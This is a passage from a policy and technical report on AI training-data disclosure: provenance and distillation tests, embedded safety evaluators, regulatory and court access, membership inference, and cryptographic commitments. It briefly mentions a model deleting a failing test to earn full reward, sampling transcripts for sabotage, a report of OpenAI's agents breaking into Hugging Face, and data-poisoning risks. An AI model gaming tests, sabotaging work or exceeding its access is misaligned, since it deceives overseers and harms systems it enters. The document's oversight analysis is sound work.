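If a company hides the origin of its model, outsiders can look for similarities to other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only the ability to send prompts. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. Prompts with an obvious continuation are useless because almost any two models would continue them the same way.

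Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester compares the suspect with control models that are known not to be its parents. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent on a share *μ* of *T* prompts, and with a control on a share *μ<sub>c</sub>*, the test statistic is

*z* = (*μ* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*) / √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / *T*]

where *p* is the average of the two shares. The tester accepts the possible parent only if it beats every control by a statistically significant margin, with a correction for making several comparisons.

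Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 33% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. With 1,000 prompts, *z* is 1.44, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, *z* is 2.50, and the chance falls to 0.6%. Using more prompts makes it possible to detect weaker similarities, but two models can also be slightly similar because they trained on the same web pages.

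The results show this trade-off. Precision is the share of the test's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test finds.

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

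Precision was close to 100% when the tester named one possible parent in advance, as a company in a licence dispute would. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. The choice of controls matters because a medical model will resemble another medical model more than a general chatbot, even if the two medical models are unrelated.

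These error rates come from models far smaller than today's frontier systems and from developers who weren't trying to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues say that someone who knew about the test could alter a model's outputs to hide the resemblance.

Testers with access to the weights can look for deeper similarities. Someone trying to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison of weights by shuffling the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score that is harder to defeat this way. In derivatives of four model families of about 7 billion parameters, shuffling left the score practically unchanged, but the simple comparison lost over 93% of its signal.

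Testing these methods requires models of known parentage. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that the "base model" label on a download page can't be used to establish this, because the tool is supposed to audit that label. Its benchmark instead uses 15 models whose origins their publishers documented elsewhere, and 107 pairs of unrelated models. Even if a method made no errors on those 107 pairs, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, which is high for an accusation of theft. *SELF* (2025) warns that with one earlier method, a dishonest accuser can also choose inputs that make unrelated models look alike.

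### Detecting distillation

Cedar's link to Birch is harder to detect because Cedar was trained on Birch's answers and has none of its weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the student model with an earlier version of itself. It measures how well each version predicts text from a possible teacher, using a "loss" that is lower for better predictions. The teacher's score is the earlier version's loss minus the student's.

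For example, suppose a student model's loss fell from 0.9 to 0.8 on teacher X's text and from 1.4 to 1.0 on teacher Y's text. The student still predicts X's text better, but Y is more likely to be its teacher because its loss fell four times as much on Y's text.

When the true teacher was among four candidates, the method identified it almost perfectly for 19 student models that the researchers had trained. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from it. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

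Investigators usually face the harder question of whether any of the candidates taught the student at all. The method was correct in 83% of cases for new students of teachers that the researchers had used to calibrate it, but in only 60.5% for new teachers, where guessing would be correct about half the time. Its formal test also detected only one of the seven students taught by a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

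The method has a serious weakness when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. Given only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it never identified R1 as the teacher. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide or summarise the reasoning, so the method may fail for the teachers whose owners worry most about distillation. The method also requires a suitable earlier version of the student and access to its token probabilities, which the developer may not provide.

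Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B may have learned from DeepSeek-R1, and that R1 may have learned from OpenAI's o1, but they call these results preliminary. One co-author works at OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tests another method, which looks for the individual questions used in distillation. It scored 0.855, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while older methods scored below 0.5. The method provides useful evidence about a set of questions but is too unreliable to establish whether any one of them was used.

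Tests like these can expose a false or incomplete record, but they can't replace record-keeping. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that a model used to filter the training data or convert scanned pages into text may leave no detectable trace in the final model's weights.

### Trust, missing records and trade secrets

Critics can object that outsiders must still trust the operator of a platform like AIBoMGen, because whoever controls the signing key can issue false records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, and that secure hardware could later reduce the need for trust. Both ideas seem reasonable for a supplier of small medical models, but it is hard to imagine a frontier developer handing its data and unreleased models to an outside training service.

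Such a developer could run the recording software itself. It would need a separate recorder for each of its many private systems for collecting data, training, generating synthetic text and testing. But much of the information already exists, because the developer has to save copies of the model and its settings to restart a run after a crash. The developer could also send an outsider a hash of each day's log, which would prevent it from quietly rewriting the log later. It could still leave something out on the day, but a log from the time is better evidence than a summary written from memory after release.

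Missing upstream records are the hardest problem for a single company to solve. For the four models that Adhikesaven and colleagues studied, 75% to 82% of the links led to other organisations. A large software company that tested the SPDX format could automatically fill only 40% of the fields for models it had obtained from others. The sensible response is to write "unknown" for missing information. Buyers would then know which suppliers to ask, and each new record would leave the next developer less to reconstruct, though this wouldn't recover the history of an old dataset.

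A full record would reveal more of a developer's methods than a list of its data would, because it also includes the settings and the order of the training steps. But a developer can keep a record without publishing it. Wang and colleagues propose private records that a company can combine with public ones to trace a fault in a public dataset to its own products without revealing how it built them. *Trust in Software Supply Chains* (2023) proposes sharing AI bills of materials through verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements. Cedar's developer could use one to show a hospital that an auditor had checked the licences for its data, while disclosing the data mixture and settings only to the auditor.

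## The view that details should go only to vetted parties

People who favour vetted access want developers to keep detailed item-level records but show many of them only to outsiders who accept a duty of confidentiality, such as regulators, auditors and court experts. The public would get these outsiders' conclusions. A hospital, for example, could rely on an auditor's statement about Cedar's licences without seeing the training data.

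### Why some records should stay confidential

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. For example, suppose a developer filters papers on making viruses more contagious out of its training data. A log of everything the filter removed would let outsiders check the filter, but it would also show someone who wanted to make such a virus which papers to read. The logs of a red team, a group of testers who try to get a model to break its rules, contain the prompts that worked, which anyone could reuse until the developer fixed the weakness.

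Publishing other records would expose people. Users' conversations with a chatbot reveal far more than a list of titles and web addresses, and removing names doesn't always protect the users' privacy. A neighbour could recognise a user who mentions her street, her job and a rare disease in the same conversation.

A list of sources could also help someone tamper with a model by planting text in its training data, which researchers call poisoning. If the list showed that a developer copies a small gardening forum every month, an attacker could post there and expect the text to reach the next dataset. If a listed site had closed, the attacker might be able to buy its domain and put new pages there. Publishing the list after training wouldn't endanger the finished model, but developers often reuse sources for the next one. Content hashes are a partial defence. A developer that downloads a listed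 page again can reject it if its hash has changed, but hashes can't protect a source that the developer visits to collect new text.

There are good reasons to show some records only to vetted parties, but they don't apply to every record. The entry for a news photograph wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and attackers can already guess that developers use Wikipedia. A developer could publish the harmless entries and show the rest to an auditor. The auditor would also have to check how the developer had sorted them, because the developer might label an embarrassing record as hazardous.

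### Three designs for confidential disclosure

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, information that was too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what they could share before a training run begins, including the expected dates, computing power and capabilities, the planned safety tests, and a description of the training data. That description could cover how far the data include biological sequences, which might give a model dangerous biological skills, and what the company has done to prevent data poisoning. Some of this could be public. For example, a company might announce that its security meets its commitments but tell only its government how.

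Belfield points out that a government could check such figures against each other. A common rule of thumb for training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of calculations, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens. Suppose a company reports 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for a model with 100 billion parameters. That is enough computing power for about 167 trillion tokens. If the company reports only 10 trillion tokens, the government has good reason to ask about the difference. There may be an innocent explanation, such as many passes through the same data. But a company could also get all its totals right and leave a pirated library out of the description.

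*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government database where developers would have to register frontier models before release. Each entry would cover the amount, type and provenance of the training data and the methods and results of the developer's tests. Developers would confirm or update it twice a year. The registry would be "pragmatically confidential" and would ask mostly for information that developers already have. This keeps the burden on them low, but officials would still see only descriptions and averages.

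*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and others, is the only one of the three designs that would plausibly give anyone outside the company records of individual items. Independent auditors would use non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, they work continuously and could detect attempts by the company to deceive them. The levels would help outsiders, who can't see the evidence, judge how thorough an audit was.

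### What the companies have delivered

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic started first. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

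Four of the arrangements show how widely the terms vary. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the company's risk assessors see them | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
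| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on chemical and biological weapons for a review of one chapter of a risk report | A narrow topic | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Relevant code and datasets; reinforcement learning runs with rewards and available reasoning | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Its conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from training and test runs | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Its own report, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request redactions |

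METR's work at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can query versions of the model from different points in the run. It can also read training and testing transcripts and the records of systems that monitor for misbehaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

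These evaluators can therefore read item-level records that no public summary contains. A transcript with its reward shows what the developer's scoring program encouraged in one attempt. If the model deleted a failing test and still earned full marks, an evaluator could see that in the transcript, even though the average reward for the run would look excellent. But the evaluators are looking for misbehaving models, not for copyright or privacy violations, so an illustrator won't learn from them whether her drawings are in the training data.

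OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme, agrees that it doesn't keep the promise. It is too early to judge the results, because Transluce's six weeks run from early December to at least mid-January and Apollo's work will take four months.

### What regulators can demand

A company can't opt out of a regulator's powers the way it can end a voluntary arrangement. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the type and provenance of the training data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data. For models that pose systemic risks, it must also describe the developer's evaluation methods and results in detail.

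Article 91 goes beyond these descriptions by letting the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access that may extend to the source code. It could probably use Article 91 to request single items, for instance to check whether a developer had respected one publisher's opt-out. A request for that publisher's pages would be much easier to defend as necessary than a request for the complete training set.

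So far the Commission has asked for less. It sent the first requests under its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. One set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to companies that hadn't published a training data summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these companies had to supply a summary and describe how they comply with copyright law. Developers of new models should already have published this summary.

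By November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These questions are more specific, but they concern incidents rather than training data or individual test results.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Such audits can cover individual items only if auditors can choose which records to open. An auditor can confirm from a company's policies that it has a filter for medical records, but has to look at some of the documents that passed through the filter to find out whether it works.

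### How courts inspect single items

US courts have gone further than regulators because a copyright claim concerns particular works. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors and OpenAI agreed in 2024 on a procedure for inspecting training data. OpenAI would put the data on a secured computer without internet access, in a secured room at its San Francisco office. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement and couldn't bring phones or other recording devices. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

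A court can let vetted experts inspect training data under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. An expert who finds a novel in the data can tell the court, but can't give the file to a competitor or post it online. The expert can also search the text for excerpts from the novel.

Such a search still depends on the developer's equipment. In a separate case, *The New York Times* and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines the company provided. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the experts had to redo a lot of their work. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change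 the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, experts need to be able to keep their results where the inspected company can't delete them.

The newspapers also wanted to know what ChatGPT told its users. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

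The complete sample is valuable because it lets experts calculate how often conversations reproduce newspaper articles. If one in 100,000 did, the sample would contain about 200 such conversations, and the experts could estimate the rate to within about 14%. They could also find paraphrases that OpenAI's search terms might have missed. But the order covers outputs, not training data. A long passage copied word for word is good evidence that the model trained on the article, but the absence of such a passage from the sample proves very little. The order also intrudes on the privacy of users who weren't parties to the case and never agreed to let newspaper lawyers read their conversations.

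The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* produced a public list of works from evidence that had been confidential. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The judge wanted a definite list of works before he gave the settlement preliminary approval, so the parties had to remove duplicates and identify which books qualified. A book needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number) and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. This left about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. Authors and publishers could search the list on the settlement website by title, author, publisher or book number.

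This is probably the best example of what an illustrator or novelist wants from disclosure, which is a free search for a particular work. It also shows that a court can publish titles without giving anyone the books. But the list covers only works that Anthropic downloaded from those libraries, and a match doesn't prove that the company trained a model on the book. A book that Anthropic did download may also be missing from the list because it lacked a timely registration.

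Courts also mostly help those who can afford to sue or who belong to a group that sues. Kochetkov describes US court rulings as precise but fragmentary, and notes that they come only after litigation. Few illustrators could pay experts to spend weeks in a secured room. A trusted intermediary, like the one the European Parliament proposes, could help them without a lawsuit and still keep the list confidential.

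### Staff, independence and unpublished findings

Companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be chosen again has a reason to avoid offending them. OpenAI also had to approve each member of Transluce's team. Commercial ties add to the problem. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

Some safeguards reduce this pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to walk away from a bad agreement. But companies still choose their own evaluators. A public body could assign auditors to companies instead, as courts sometimes appoint their own experts, which would address the problem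 more directly than a rule about payment.

The shortage of staff is harder to fix. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

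More time would help, but reviewers still couldn't read everything. Reviewing every transcript from a single benchmark can take one person nearly three years, and Apollo's team of six has four months.

Evaluators can learn a lot from a random sample. If they read *n* randomly chosen transcripts and find no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Reading 3,000 would put it below about one in 1,000. This is less reassuring the more the company uses the model. At a million runs a day, a rate just below one in 1,000 could still mean nearly 1,000 cases daily.

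Regulators are short of capacity too. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is working on secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let it repeat a company's tests but not find out what was in the training data.

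The calculation for a random sample also assumes that the evaluators draw the sample. If the company picks the transcripts, 3,000 clean ones are very weak evidence about the rest. Interviews have the same problem, because Apollo can talk freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. An employee who has noticed a problem might mention it in a message but never in a formal report.

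OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It has also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. These are reasonable terms for a first attempt, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps that agreement. Transluce's approach is more useful to outsiders because Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

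Outside reviewers' findings might not be made public. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported before the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it.

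Some delay is justified. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A finding such as a working attack on a widely used model should wait. But the delay would need a deadline, or a problem that the company never fixed would stay secret.

Evaluators can also say which of their conclusions rely on evidence they can't share. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received five passages that the company had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, so that readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

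Vetted parties also become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An evaluator that kept copies of several companies' training records would be a much more attractive target, so it makes sense for assessors to work on the developer's premises and devices, as Transluce will. But the company under inspection then controls the machines, a disadvantage the newspapers discovered.

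Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI to act, but it is part of the organisation that controls the company. If a regulator also received the unredacted findings, someone outside that organisation could compare them with the redacted report and see whether OpenAI had removed dangerous details or merely embarrassing ones.

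## Whether outsiders can check that a disclosure is true and complete

Evaluators inside a company and experts in a secured room can read real records, but they still have to check whether the records match what the developer did. If a list of training data includes items the developer never used, its precision falls, which is the share of listed items that the developer used. If the list omits items the developer did use, its recall falls, which is the share of used items that appear on the list.

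Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 books and publishes a list of 400, 380 of which it actually used. The list's precision is 95%, but its recall is only 38%. Most cheating would probably lower recall, because a developer has more reason to hide a pirated book than to invent an entry. But a developer might also list licensed textbooks it never used, to explain where its model learned chemistry.

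Recall is harder to check than precision. A verifier can test precision by picking listed items at random and looking for evidence of each. To test recall, she needs items that aren't on the list, and she doesn't know which ones to try. If she tries 100 famous unlisted novels and finds no sign of them in the model, the developer may still have trained on another. Shen and colleagues consider recall very difficult to verify for this reason.

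A verifier can measure recall directly by taking a random sample of the data that went into the model and looking up each item on the disclosed list. If all of 3,000 sampled items are there, recall is probably above 99.9%. But the sample has to come from the developer's computers, and the developer could show the verifier one training run and conceal another. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that supplies training data, describes how a company could do this by training on privately scraped text, continuing with the trust's data, and reporting only the trust's data.

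### What the finished model reveals

Outsiders who have only the model can try membership inference, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, meaning the model predicts it better, so the simplest test flags texts with an unusually low loss. But a model also predicts clichés and standard legal phrases well without having seen the particular document, so better tests compare the model with a reference model, a similar one that didn't train on the text.

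Researchers often report a test's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But a test can have a fairly high AUC and still be unable to identify any single text with confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues for measuring how many training texts a test identifies while rarely wrongly flagging other texts.

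Membership inference tests have mostly worked poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried them on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in most settings the tests barely beat guessing. One reason is that developers train on huge datasets and make few passes through them, so each text leaves little trace. Some earlier tests had looked better, according to Duan and colleagues, because the training texts and comparison texts came from different periods, so a test could succeed by telling old text from new.

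Earlier membership inference tests might have been too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by training more than 4,000 reference models, which no rightholder could afford to do. The attacks targeted models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When a model had made one pass through an amount of data typical for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. For a small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

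Detecting training data is also unreliable in larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests for detecting training data on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data are public. The best average AUC was 0.68. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data.

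Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated a late stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, covering 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents inserted. The original model had seen the same data in the same order except for these insertions, so it was an almost perfect reference, which an outsider investigating a commercial model would not have.

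Even so, when they allowed false alarms on 1% of unused documents, the basic test identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. A version that accounted for how much the evidence varied within each document identified 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of source raised this to 31.4%, mostly because short forum posts became easier to detect. Without a reference model, no test identified more than 1.6%.

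Repetition made a large difference here too. For scientific papers, the basic test detected 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs. Still, a famous poem that appears on hundreds of websites is probably much easier to detect than an obscure novel.

Fine-tuning data are easier to detect too. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) detected 66.3% of the Wikipedia texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so this result may not hold for frontier models.

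### What a flagged document means

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false accusations if few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 articles, of which the developer used 100. If the test detects 5% of used articles and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones, it will flag about 5 articles correctly and 9 wrongly.

| | Articles | Flagged | Not flagged |
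|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Not used | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14 | 986 |

Only 5 of the 14 flagged articles were in the training data, so the chance that a flagged article was used is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.36, or 36%

A negative result is even less informative. Of the 986 articles that the test didn't flag, 95 (9.6%) were in the training data, almost the same as the 10% the publisher started with.

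When the basic test by Banaei and colleagues flags a document, the chance that the document was in the training data depends on what share of all the tested documents were. The chance would be 79% if half were, 17% if one in 20 were, and 0.8% if one in 500 were. A publisher usually doesn't know this share, so it can't calculate the chance that a flagged document was used.

Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger, because small signals add up. In the same experiment, a test needed only 13 pairs of documents, each matching one from the collection with a similar one the model had never seen, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the usual 5% significance level. This could help a newspaper with a large archive more than a novelist with two books. But the 13-pair result required the near-perfect reference model. With the earlier checkpoint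 that OLMo's developers had published, the test needed 87 pairs.

### The problem of proving use

The calculation for the publisher assumed a known rate of false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model, so membership inference can't prove that a developer used a particular text. To measure the rate properly, an investigator would have to train the same model many times without the text and count how often the test still flagged the text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training method, and they couldn't afford the repeated training anyway.

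One substitute is to run the test on texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. The model may predict these less well simply because they mention new events and people. An author could instead compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a book changes what other people write. A model that never saw a Harry Potter novel would still find the name "Harry Potter" more likely than a name J. K. Rowling had rejected, because it appears so often in reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles.

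In the experiment with OLMo 2, inserting scientific papers also made the model better at predicting similar papers it hadn't seen. Log-likelihood per token rose by an average of 0.042 on these unseen papers, and inserting a particular paper added only 0.023 more. An investigator without well-matched comparison papers could easily mistake general learning about a field for training on one paper.

This objection seems decisive against using a score from such a test as proof in court. It matters less when a verifier uses the score to decide which entries to inspect first. A developer could also make detection harder by paraphrasing works before training, an evasion that *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers.

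### Planted markers and copied passages

An author who plans ahead can avoid the problem with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing a meaningless string at random from a set of possible strings and hiding it in a web page before a developer collects the page. The author later ranks all the possible strings by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the planted one, it is no more likely than any other to come near the top. The chance that it ranks among the best *k* of *N* strings is therefore at most

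*k* / *N*

With 1,000 possible strings, the chosen one would rank in the top five by chance at most once in 200 cases. The author can calculate this without knowing anything about the training data. The calculation holds only if the choice of string had no effect on other pages, so a meaningless string is better than a memorable phrase.

A watermark spreads the marker through the text instead. The author uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and prefers green words when writing. If a model's output later contains far more green words than expected, the model probably learned from the marked text. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a watermark for test questions with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. In experiments with four models and three datasets, the watermark reliably detected fine-tuning on the marked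 questions, and it could still work after light editing.

Planted markers are among the few outside checks that directly test whether a disclosure is complete. If a developer's list omits a website but its model ranks the site's hidden string first out of a million, then almost certainly either the list is incomplete or somebody copied the string to another site. But markers can't help with works that are already online. Developers may also strip hidden text when they clean a page, and a string that the model saw only once may leave too weak a trace to detect. Repeating the string across a site would strengthen the trace but also make the string easier to filter out.

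Verbatim copying is another kind of evidence. A model that produces several paragraphs of a novel word for word from a short prompt is unlikely to have done so by coincidence, so Zhang and colleagues accept such copying as sound evidence when the passage is long and hard to predict. It doesn't show which file the developer used, because the words could come from a review or a pirated copy. The model may also have pieced the passage together from fragments, as in the experiments described earlier, in which case the developer could truthfully say that the passage wasn't in its data.

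### Committing to a list

Outsiders can check a disclosure much better with the developer's help. A first step is to stop the developer from changing its list after someone asks an awkward question. The developer can commit to the list without publishing it by using a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of items into one short code. For eight items, this takes four rounds of hashing.

| Round | What the developer hashes | Result |
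|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each item | h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>5</sub>, h<sub>6</sub>, h<sub>7</sub>, h<sub>8</sub> |
| 2 | Each pair of neighbouring hashes | h<sub>12</sub>, h<sub>34</sub>, h<sub>56</sub>, h<sub>78</sub> |
| 3 | Each pair from round 2 | h<sub>1234</sub>, h<sub>5678</sub> |
| 4 | The last pair | The root |

The developer publishes only the root, which is its commitment. Changing a single letter in any item would change the root.

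Suppose a photographer wants proof that her picture is item 3. The developer sends her three hashes, h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>5678</sub>. She hashes her picture to get h<sub>3</sub>, combines it with h<sub>4</sub> to get h<sub>34</sub>, combines that with h<sub>12</sub> to get h<sub>1234</sub>, and combines that with h<sub>5678</sub>. If the result equals the published root, her picture is on the list. She learns nothing else about the other seven items.

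Each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of items the tree can hold, so a proof for *N* items needs log<sub>2</sub>*N* hashes, rounded up. Ten billion items need 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, it can also prove that an item is missing by showing the two neighbouring entries that the item's hash would fall between. Someone must first check that the whole list is in order. The proof also doesn't rule out a resized copy of a picture, because the copy has a different hash.

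A valid proof shows only that an item is on the committed list. The developer could commit to ten billion harmless web pages and train on something else. Recording the training run in the same way doesn't fully solve this problem. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that links a committed dataset to the model's initial and final weights. An auditor can confirm that nobody altered the ledger, but not that the developer carried out the training it describes.

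### Proof of training data

To connect a list with a model, a verifier has to check the training itself. Repeating the whole run would settle most questions, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) instead has the developer save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, so that a verifier can repeat selected stretches between them. This method was meant to establish who had trained a model, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the idea to enforcing rules on training.

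Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned it into a method for checking the data, which they call proof of training data. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, the starting number for a random number generator.
2. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. It also sets aside some items that the developer must not train on.
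3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints, which divide the run into segments.
4. It gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed and confirms the initial weights and the order of the data.
6. She tests whether each checkpoint shows fresh traces of the data from the segment just before it.
7. She looks for unusually large changes in the weights and repeats suspicious segments, along with some random ones.

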